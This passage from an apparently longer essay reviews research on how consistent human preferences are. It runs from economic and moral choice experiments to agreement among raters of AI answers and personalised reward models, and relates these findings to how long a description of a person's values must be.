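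The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if someone's choices contain no contradictions of this kind, even across a chain of several choices, some utility function fits them all. The usual consistency score, also Afriat's, measures how much every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The woman's budgets would have to shrink by 20%, so her score is 0.8.

The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. Choi and colleagues report that 23% of participants never contradicted themselves and that 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold some economists use for near-consistency. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher.

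A high score can come from a crude rule. Someone who puts every point in the blue account is perfectly consistent, even though in many rounds this means accepting fewer points for the same chance of being paid. Both accounts were equally likely to pay, so the colours shouldn't have mattered. When the researchers added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped, the average score fell to 0.733. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, also shows that a person with less stable preferences can get a higher score than someone with more stable ones. The Dutch results still show that most people's choices are far from random, but we can't use the scores to rank people by how settled their preferences are.

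### Do people's preferences run in circles?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. He expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and take the better chance. From 18 students, he selected eight who seemed prone to this and offered them each of the ten pairs 20 times. For some students, the gambles they chose most often in each pair did form cycles.

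Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to where she is teaching. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes each day. Over several weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, which is Condorcet's voting cycle with days instead of voters.

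They therefore tested whether each student's choices could have come from someone who always has a proper ranking, though not always the same one. If so, the probabilities of choosing among any three options must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The academic barely passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. To pass, someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

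Six of Tversky's eight students broke this rule somewhere, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't selected for inconsistency, using three sets of gambles. Only one student broke the rule by a statistically significant margin, in two of the three sets. The test was fairly sensitive, since it detected about 77% of simulated people whose choices broke the rule.

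This is good evidence against circular preferences at any one moment, but it doesn't show that each student had one stable utility function. There are 120 ways to rank five gambles, and under the model a person can switch freely among them. Describing such a person could take up to 119 probabilities, since all 120 must sum to one, whereas Tversky's explanation of the cycles fits in a sentence. But the description can be short if we know why the ranking changes, just as "she goes to the nearest place" covers all of the academic's choices.

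Researchers still disagree about how to read such data. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) considers people whose preferences change and who also make errors when reporting them. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task. They found that a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time fitted most individuals very well, and that many people's majority choices formed cycles the model predicted. But according to *Risky Decision Making*, several recent attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern failed. Ranyard and Taylor's cycles are also in majority choices, and the academic would produce such cycles too.

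### Changing an answer on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times, and paid them for one randomly selected round. When other questions separated the repeats, 90% of participants changed at least one answer. Participants then answered questions three times in a row, having been told in advance about the repetition, and 71% still changed an answer. Most of these participants said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, often to spread their risk.

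Nearly all the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have a simulated coin flip decide, and 29% did this at least once. In shorter follow-up experiments, people also gave varying answers about whether to take money now or later (34%) and how to divide money between participants (42%).

Forgetfulness or a change of mood can't easily explain this, since the repeats came seconds apart. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion depends on preferences staying fixed across consecutive questions. Preferences that fluctuated from one second to the next could produce the same answers.

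More recent results are mixed. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) reproduced the original finding and reports that neither difficulty nor mental load explains it. People varied their answers more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, conflicted. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney) used an experiment to separate three explanations for why people choose mixtures of two options. Random variation in choice explained most cases, while a real taste for mixing explained few.

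Deliberate variation would be part of a person's values, but it can be described briefly. "When two options are close, choose each some of the time" is a short rule, and someone who follows it will look noisy to a researcher who assumes each question has one right answer.

### Constructed preferences or noisy ones

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a different kind of inconsistency in 1971. One of their gambles offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

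If people had stable preferences and only made random mistakes, we might expect about as many reversals in the opposite direction, but those were rare. A common explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues more generally that people often form a preference when asked for it, so the way of asking helps determine the answer.

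The alternative is that people have stable preferences but express them with noise. The two views predict different results in several experiments:

- If researchers repeat the same question many times, noise should average out. If they ask in two ways, such as by price and by choice, the two averages should agree. Constructed preferences can leave a gap between them however many times people answer.
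- Noise should matter most when two options are nearly tied. A change of wording could shift constructed preferences in a predictable direction even when one option had looked clearly better.
- With practice, constructed preferences may settle, and the settled preference may depend on which questions came first. Practice should make a noisy person more accurate without changing what they prefer.

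Preference reversals are strong evidence that people construct their preferences when asked, at least for unfamiliar gambles. They don't show that everything people want is equally changeable. For example, a parent who can't put a consistent price on a lottery ticket may have no doubt about wanting their child to live.

Constructing preferences when asked also doesn't necessarily make people's values more complex. If attention shifts the same way for everyone, one rule describes the effect for all of humanity. And a preference that doesn't exist until someone asks about it adds nothing to the description of a person's values, as with the missing opinions about power stations.

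### The same kidney patients, again and again

Moral choices might be more consistent than choices about small bets, since people may take them more seriously. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and their number of dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly with the layout shuffled.

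In the larger of two studies, 52 participants repeatedly chose between two patients. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when one patient had an obviously stronger case. On three pairs that divided participants, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer. Unusual answers took longer (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for usual answers), so haste doesn't seem to explain them. People also changed their answers more when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients similar priority. Stable preferences with some noise would produce this pattern, but so would indifference or deliberate variation on close calls.

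Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than models of different people, which agreed about 74% of the time.

But the comparison probably makes people look less distinctive than they are. Sixty choices aren't enough to identify a rule exactly, so even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only about 88%. The models of different people also used all of each person's sessions, which should have made them more accurate than the single-session models. With only one session each, agreement between people would probably have been lower than 74%.

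Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and tried to work out why answers change. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers sorted participants by how stable their answers and the models fitted to each session were. The 147 people who were relatively stable on both measures relied increasingly on the features they considered most important. The 153 who were relatively unstable on both changed the weights they gave to features considerably from one session to the next.

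Either pattern could reflect a real change in moral views or something less meaningful. Someone who uses fewer features in the fifth session may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining their views. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then began to use it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. This participant seems to have been forming a preference during the interview. Alternatively, they may have cared about quality of life all along and only just connected it with working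 hours, in which case their values stayed the same and their understanding of the question improved.

### Learning one person's morals from a crowd

The Moral Machine is a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) reports that it received over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and countries fell into three broad clusters.

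Each visitor typically answers only about a dozen questions, too few to estimate many moral weights separately. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) addresses this with a hierarchical model. The model estimates a group's typical weights and how much its members vary, then combines both with each person's answers to estimate that person's weights.

Suppose a group gives youth an average weight of 10, and members' weights have a variance of 4. One man's answers suggest a weight of 16, but he gave so few that this estimate has an error variance of 12. Because 4 is a third of 12, the model gives the group average three times as much influence as his own answers, and estimates his weight at 11.5.

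This is a practical version of describing one person given everyone else. If people resemble their group, a few answers from each person are enough for a useful estimate. But when data are scarce, the method makes people look alike by design. The man's true weight might be 16, and we would need more answers from him to find out.

### A few numbers or a few types

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about six general economic preferences: patience, risk taking, altruism, trust, returning favours and punishing unfairness. They selected most of their 12 questions because the answers predicted choices in experiments with real money. Preferences varied more within countries than between them, as in the surveys of broader values. Altruism, trust and willingness to return favours tended to go together, so a person's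 six scores can be described slightly more briefly than by listing six separate numbers.

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), by Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk, reports an experiment in which 174 students repeatedly chose how to divide money between themselves and someone else, and did so again three months later. The researchers used a statistical model to find groups of students with similar preferences. About half the students were moderately altruistic, about 40% were strongly altruistic, and about 10% mainly disliked having less than the other person. No purely selfish type emerged. The types were stable over three months and predicted behaviour in other games about as well as separate estimates for each student did.

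If that held for all values, humanity would resemble the invented population with sixteen types, and describing each person would add only a couple of bits to a list. But the students were all in Switzerland, and the experiment covered only how people divide money, so two strongly altruistic people could give away equal amounts and still disagree about abortion, animals and God.

### What a short model of a narrow task can show

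In the smaller kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, each patient had four features, each with three possible values. That makes 81 possible patients and 3,240 pairs, so an arbitrary set of answers would take 3,240 bits to write down. A rule that weights the four features takes about 16 bits, at four bits per weight. The researchers' models, some more flexible than this rule, predicted about 91% of a typical participant's choices, so people clearly weren't answering arbitrarily.

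The minimum length of a full description depends on the other 9% of choices. If they are noise, they add almost nothing. If they are exceptions the person would make every time, recording which answers break the rule could take about 1,400 bits, many times the length of the rule. Repeating questions can distinguish noise from consistent exceptions, but the study repeated only six pairs.

Work on the Moral Machine suggests that some apparent errors are systematic. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), researchers compared a simple model of people's choices with a neural network trained on the same data. They looked for a missing principle wherever the network predicted choices that the simple model missed. One such principle was that people blame adults more than children for crossing the road illegally. Each new principle lengthened the model a little but covered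 many choices, so people seemed to be following further general rules rather than a separate rule for every case.

Even a perfect model of such a task would say little about how long a whole value system is. A person's answers follow from their values and the questions, so, leaving noise aside,

K(answers in the task) ≤ K(value system) + K(task) + c.

If a person's answers to a simple task took a long description, that would therefore be evidence that their value system is complex. A short description wouldn't show that it is simple, because the task may involve only a small part of what the person cares about. The kidney experiments describe each patient with four to eight facts and leave out nearly everything else that might matter, such as whether the patient wants the operation. Some participants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* wanted more information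 before deciding who should get the kidney, and said it might change their answer.

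## Raters of AI answers: disagreement with others and with themselves

Ratings of AI answers cover far more of what people care about than choices between kidney patients do, since people ask chatbots about grief, politics, cooking and almost everything else. Developers also use these ratings to decide how AI systems should behave, so it matters whether raters disagree because they want different things or because individual raters are inconsistent.

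### How ratings become a reward model

The usual way to turn raters' choices between two answers to a question into a reward model's scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), with the question left out,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

where R(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, a rater picks either with a probability of 50%. A gap of 1.1 points raises the probability of picking the better answer to 75%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

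The formula gives each answer a single score, whoever is rating it. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Consensus* that this treats everyone's choices as evidence about one shared preference function and disagreement as random variation.

Suppose 100 people compare a short answer with a long one, and 75 pick the short one. Perhaps each of the 100 slightly prefers short answers and picks the short one 75% of the time. Or perhaps 75 people always want short answers and 25 always want long ones. The reward model learns the same gap of 1.1 points between the two answers' scores in both cases. But one preference and a noise level describe everybody in the first case, while a full description of the second needs two preferences and a record of who holds which. Developers could tell the cases apart by asking the same people again.

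### How often raters agree with each other

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the people rating answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Better-qualified raters don't necessarily agree more. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Each expert had at least a master's degree and had passed a test on 20 practice pairs. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

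Raters who flipped coins would agree half the time, so researchers often use kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.428, so the experts' agreement was about 43% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348), as we would expect if taste matters more in the arts.

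The task was also hard by design. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. They didn't allow ties, so an expert who saw no difference still had to choose.

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters disagreed more often about whether either answer was better than about which one was. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers dropped one person who agreed less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

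Some disagreement may also come from how people read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so raters had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Raters often skipped the later parts of answers. Those who re-read tended to agree more with others, while longer reading times were associated with less agreement. The longer times could be a sign of uncertainty, as with the kidney choices, where people took longer over their unusual answers.

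### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements between raters are not mistakes. They examined two collections of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with several raters per pair of answers. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

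| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The standard reward models in the study still favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed about a pair as when they agreed, so a chatbot trained on those models' scores would learn to satisfy one side of the disagreement.

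The table shows what raters could have disagreed about, but not whether the same raters would disagree again if asked a second time. Someone who prefers a short answer about necklaces today may want a long one tomorrow. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the answers, and the preferences could still be partly noise.

If these explanations are right, many disagreements take little information to describe. A few numbers might describe the length and layout a person prefers, and those numbers would cover thousands of ratings. These preferences would also have little to do with what most people mean by values.

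But ratings may be mostly about style, because chatbots rarely offer a choice between values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers on offer are secular, people's choices can't reveal this difference. Four ordinary answers from the same model included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Low disagreement about values in ordinary ratings is therefore weak evidence that people share the same values.

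Forcing a choice can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not. One question was when Malaysia became independent, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 questions, and a majority accepted more than one answer for 79% of the questions.

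Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had more than one majority-supported answer, close to the observed 79%. So the study shows that people find most answers acceptable, but the 79% doesn't show that they agree on which ones.

### How often raters agree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

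The scale had five options, including "about the same", and moving to that option counted as a change, so someone who clicked at random would have matched an earlier preference 40% of the time, not 50%. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68.0% would be about 11 points either way even if the comparisons were all independent, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. That difference does fit the kidney and lottery experiments, though, where people mostly changed their answers on close calls.

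People can have fairly steady preferences and still agree with themselves only 68% of the time. Suppose a rater has a favourite in each pair of answers and picks it 80% of the time. If he judges each pair twice, he picks his favourite both times with a probability of 0.8², or 64%, and the other answer both times with a probability of 0.2², or 4%, which adds up to 68%.

If a woman has exactly the same values as the man and also picks the favourite 80% of the time, she and the man agree 68% of the time too, by the same arithmetic. So two people with identical values can disagree on almost a third of pairs. Likewise, the experts who compared research reports could all have had identical values if each picked the better report about 83% of the time.

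The same 68% could come from someone who is certain about 36% of pairs and flips a coin for the rest. This person has firm preferences about fewer things, so a description of those preferences might be shorter. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish this person from the man who picks his favourite 80% of the time in every pair.

### Why figures from different tasks can't be subtracted

Experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and ChatGPT users agreed with themselves 68.0% of the time. This difference doesn't show that people agree more with strangers than with themselves, because the experts were trained and couldn't call a tie, while the ChatGPT users judged answers about their own lives on a five-point scale. The pairs of answers also differed in difficulty. A useful comparison needs the same people, the same answers and the same scale.

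Even then, a small gap can hide a large difference in values. Suppose two people each pick their own favourite 80% of the time, but have different favourites in one pair out of five. They agree 68% of the time when they share a favourite and 32% of the time when they don't. Overall, they agree on

0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32% ≈ 61%

of pairs. Each would agree with themselves 68% of the time, so the gap is only seven points, although they really want different things in a fifth of cases. Noise makes people look more different from each other than they are, but it also shrinks the visible effect of the differences that exist.

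The choice of which items to repeat can also distort the comparison. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective texts were and later rescored 250 of them. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores. The researchers had chosen many of the texts because the first scores were far apart, so those scores probably included an unusual number of slips and misreadings, which would lower each person's correlation with themselves.

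### The same rater, nearly the same question

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a preference at all. They looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing collections, PRISM and PluriHarms.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 people and encouraged them to talk with AI models about values and controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, participants wrote an opening message and saw answers from up to four models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see.

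Some people happened to rate the same exchange more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 such cases by likely cause, classing 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

These 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, with a gap of at least 15 points in each. Some of the inconsistencies may also be rational, since PRISM participants rated several answers side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve a lower score next to a warmer one.

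The researchers also report figures for a wider set of PRISM ratings, 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair rated by the same person. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs, and the average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. For both figures to be right, the gap in that 20% would have to average at least 58 points, but the average among the 44 identical repeats was 35, so it's safer not to rely on either figure.

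*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how common inconsistency is. Its 100 participants each rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing in different words, which gave 281 cases of one person scoring both versions. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

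The 16.7% comes from only three pairs, so it depends heavily on whether those pairs are equivalent. A rater might reasonably think one wording sounds like sabotage and the other like an engineer's question. The difference in ratings would then reflect the rater's values or beliefs rather than noise.

The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the results in one direction rather than averaging out.

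Another possible explanation is that filtering for consistency may favour people who rate almost everything as harmful, because someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter removes noise but also changes whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better reward models. The result is still a reason to be cautious about humanity's majority ranking, since nearly a fifth of the verdicts changed depending on which raters were trusted.

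### Disagreement that lasts

If raters disagreed only because of noise, knowing how someone rated earlier answers would not help predict their later ratings. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested this on six collections of ratings and opinions. They trained one language model to predict a person's ratings without information about that person, and another to predict them using examples of the person's other ratings. They then measured how much lower the second model's prediction error was.

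The examples helped significantly in all four larger collections, which covered political opinions, hate speech, moral judgments and the safety of chatbot conversations, so some disagreement between raters is stable. The examples also seemed to help in PRISM, but that result was less certain because it was based on only about 8,000 ratings.

In DICES, the chatbot safety collection, a few types of rater accounted for much of the disagreement. Sorting people into two groups preserved 60% of the useful information about them. Eight groups did about as well as a separate written profile for each person, and recording which of the eight someone belongs to takes three bits. Groups were less informative in the collections on hate speech and moral judgments, perhaps because disagreements on those subjects are more individual.

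Raters' backgrounds usually predict their ratings only weakly. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics generally added little to predictions, except for political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot. The PluriHarms raters also answered questionnaires about Schwartz's values, moral foundations and empathy. Together with demographics, their answers explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

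Values could affect ratings more than the low figures suggest. Li and colleagues note that most of the variance comes from the requests, which leaves less for differences between people to explain. A short questionnaire also misses how people trade one value for another, as with Nadia's scores.

Differences between people are easier to see when the answers they choose from express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each question came with answers written to express opposite values, such as tradition and secular reasoning, along with a balanced answer and a standard one. In every country, the average participant was close to the middle, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. Answers in English from 21 language models matched the leanings of only 41% of people.

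Part of that spread must be noise, because each person made only about seven choices on each of the two main value contrasts. Even if everyone had picked at random among the two opposite answers and the balanced one, their average scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing people's scores on half of the questions with their scores on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

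Stable disagreement can come from different interpretations of a word rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could rate consistently and still disagree with the other, even though they might want the same answer in a given situation. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would have to ask raters what they thought the word meant.

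### Separating personal views from noise

Ideally, a study would divide the variation in ratings into three parts:

- what raters agree on about an answer
- each rater's lasting personal view
- occasion noise

This requires several people to rate the same answers and then do it again.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) comes close to this design. Three people rated the emojis that language models had added to sentences. Some people's tendency to give higher scores than others accounted for 29.1% of the variance, individual reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, and general differences between sentences for 7.3%. Another 32.6% was left over, and without a second round of ratings, it isn't clear how much of that is noise and how much is personal taste in particular emojis. With so few raters, removing one could change which model came first.

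Two studies of other tasks did repeat their questions. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people gave numerical judgments about unclear pictures. These judgments correlated at 0.673 between different people and at 0.788 between two occasions for the same person. The two figures can reasonably be subtracted because they come from the same task. If a simple additive model holds, about 67% of the variance is shared, 12% is personal and 21% is noise between occasions. Noise would then cause about two-thirds of the disagreement between people.

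Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100. Under the standard procedure, two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average, while one translator's two scores for the same translation differed by only 5.9. If the differences follow bell curves centred on zero, translators' own inconsistency accounts for the square of 5.9/15.9, or about 14%, of the disagreement. In a larger experiment with other translators, the same calculation gives 20% to 55%, depending on how many translations appeared on the screen at once.

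The translators could go back to earlier screens, so they may have remembered or checked their first scores, which would make the measured noise too low. Ratings of pictures and translations are also limited evidence about values. But the results show that noise can cause anything from a small part of the disagreement to most of it, and that even the screen layout may change its share.

Researchers could make the same measurement for answers that involve values. The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released with their survey, contains 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. If some of them rated the same answers again a few weeks later, the results would show how much of their disagreement lasts.

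## Predicting an individual from a model of everyone

If some of the disagreement between raters persists over time, a model trained on many people can learn the ways in which they differ. It then only needs enough information to place a new person along those differences. That amount of information is a rough estimate of K(person|population), the length of the additional description needed to specify one person given a model of people in general.

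The estimate is rough because, as in the kidney experiments, the choices a model fails to predict could be noise or could come from values it misses.

### One person as a weighted sum

An ordinary reward model gives each answer the same score for everybody. In 2025, three teams independently proposed nearly the same way to personalise it. They write person i's reward for answer y to question x as

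rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ_J φ_J(x, y),

where the J functions φ are the same for everyone and the weights w belong to the person.

Suppose two functions score answers, one for brevity and one for warmth. A curt answer scores 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and a kind, rambling one scores 1 and 4. A man who gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2 rates the curt answer at 2.6 and the rambling one at 1.6. His sister, whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7, rates them at 1.6 and 3.1. They prefer different answers, but two weights per person are enough to describe the difference.

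Training on many people's choices adjusts the functions and everyone's weights together, so nobody has to name the functions in advance. For a new person, the model keeps the functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights. If the functions were exactly right, six weights at four bits each would describe a person in 24 bits.

The training data must record who made each choice. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on pooled choices and then adjusted its last layer for each person, but the adjustment did not improve its predictions. A model of the average person may therefore lack the dimensions along which people differ, and describing someone with it could take far more information than with a model of the whole population.

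### How few answers are enough

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on PRISM, the collection of AI conversations rated by 1,500 people. They learned the functions from 643 participants and predicted the choices of 643 others, using about four earlier choices from each. They tried between 2 and 50 functions and kept the number that predicted best on separate data. They also tested the method on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, for which each new person supplied 50 choices.

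A year later, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reran LoRe on both collections and compared it with the paper's own version, which also tracks how uncertain each person's weights are and uses eight functions on PRISM. The table gives the share of new people's choices that each model predicted correctly.

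| Data | Study | Same scores for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues, LoRe | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues, own version | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Reddit | Bose and colleagues, LoRe | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Reddit | Lee and colleagues, LoRe | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Reddit | Lee and colleagues, own version | 60.4% | 62.4% |

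The ten-point gain on PRISM is much larger than the other gains, which are about two points or less. Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model, which may explain part of the difference. The quality of the shared part clearly matters. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% on PRISM for a larger model with no personal weights, which is higher than Lee and colleagues' best personalised result, though on a different split of the data.

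Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that adding functions beyond the sixth brought little improvement. Their system chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the person, and 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They then recruited 28 volunteers, learned each one's weights from 15 choices, and offered them 15 more pairs, each containing a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

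That result could partly reflect changes that any of the volunteers would have liked. *PRISM-X* included a better control, a model trained on everyone's preferences. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants talked with four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated a model trained on pooled PRISM ratings 4.3 points above a generic one, and a model that also adapted to each participant 5.8 points above it. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore required no information about the individual. The personal share may be somewhat larger than a quarter, because people tended to prefer longer answers, which both models wrote, and adjusting for length reduced the pooled model's advantage more than the personalized model's.

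Data from one person alone are much less useful. Shenfeld and colleagues needed about 25 times as much data per person when they trained a separate model for each. Separate models also did poorly in *EXACT* (2026), where reward models fitted to ten individual PRISM participants, with about 20 comparisons each, predicted 50% to 59% of choices correctly, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

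### What the gain is worth in bits

Lee and colleagues also report the probability each model gave to the choices people made, which can be converted into description length. A choice given a probability of 1 takes no bits to record, and a choice given a probability of one half takes one bit. On PRISM, each choice took an average of 0.99 bits with one set of scores for everyone and 0.92 bits with personal weights. Some of that reduction comes from more cautious predictions rather than from information about the person.

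Eight weights at four bits each take 32 bits to store. At a saving of 0.07 bits per choice, they would save more bits than they use only after roughly 430 choices, and a typical PRISM participant made about 20. These models can therefore justify only a tiny personal part. But 0.92 bits per choice remain unexplained, and we can't tell from the models how much of that is noise.

### A person in a short text

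Weights are hard to interpret, so Sorensen and colleagues described people in words. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of values that would explain those ratings, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, trained on data from other people, reads the profile and predicts the person's remaining ratings.

In each of the four larger collections, the profile preserved more than 70% of the improvement in prediction that the example ratings gave. The profile's wording also affected the predictions as expected. Given two profiles and two sets of predictions, another language model matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the collection.

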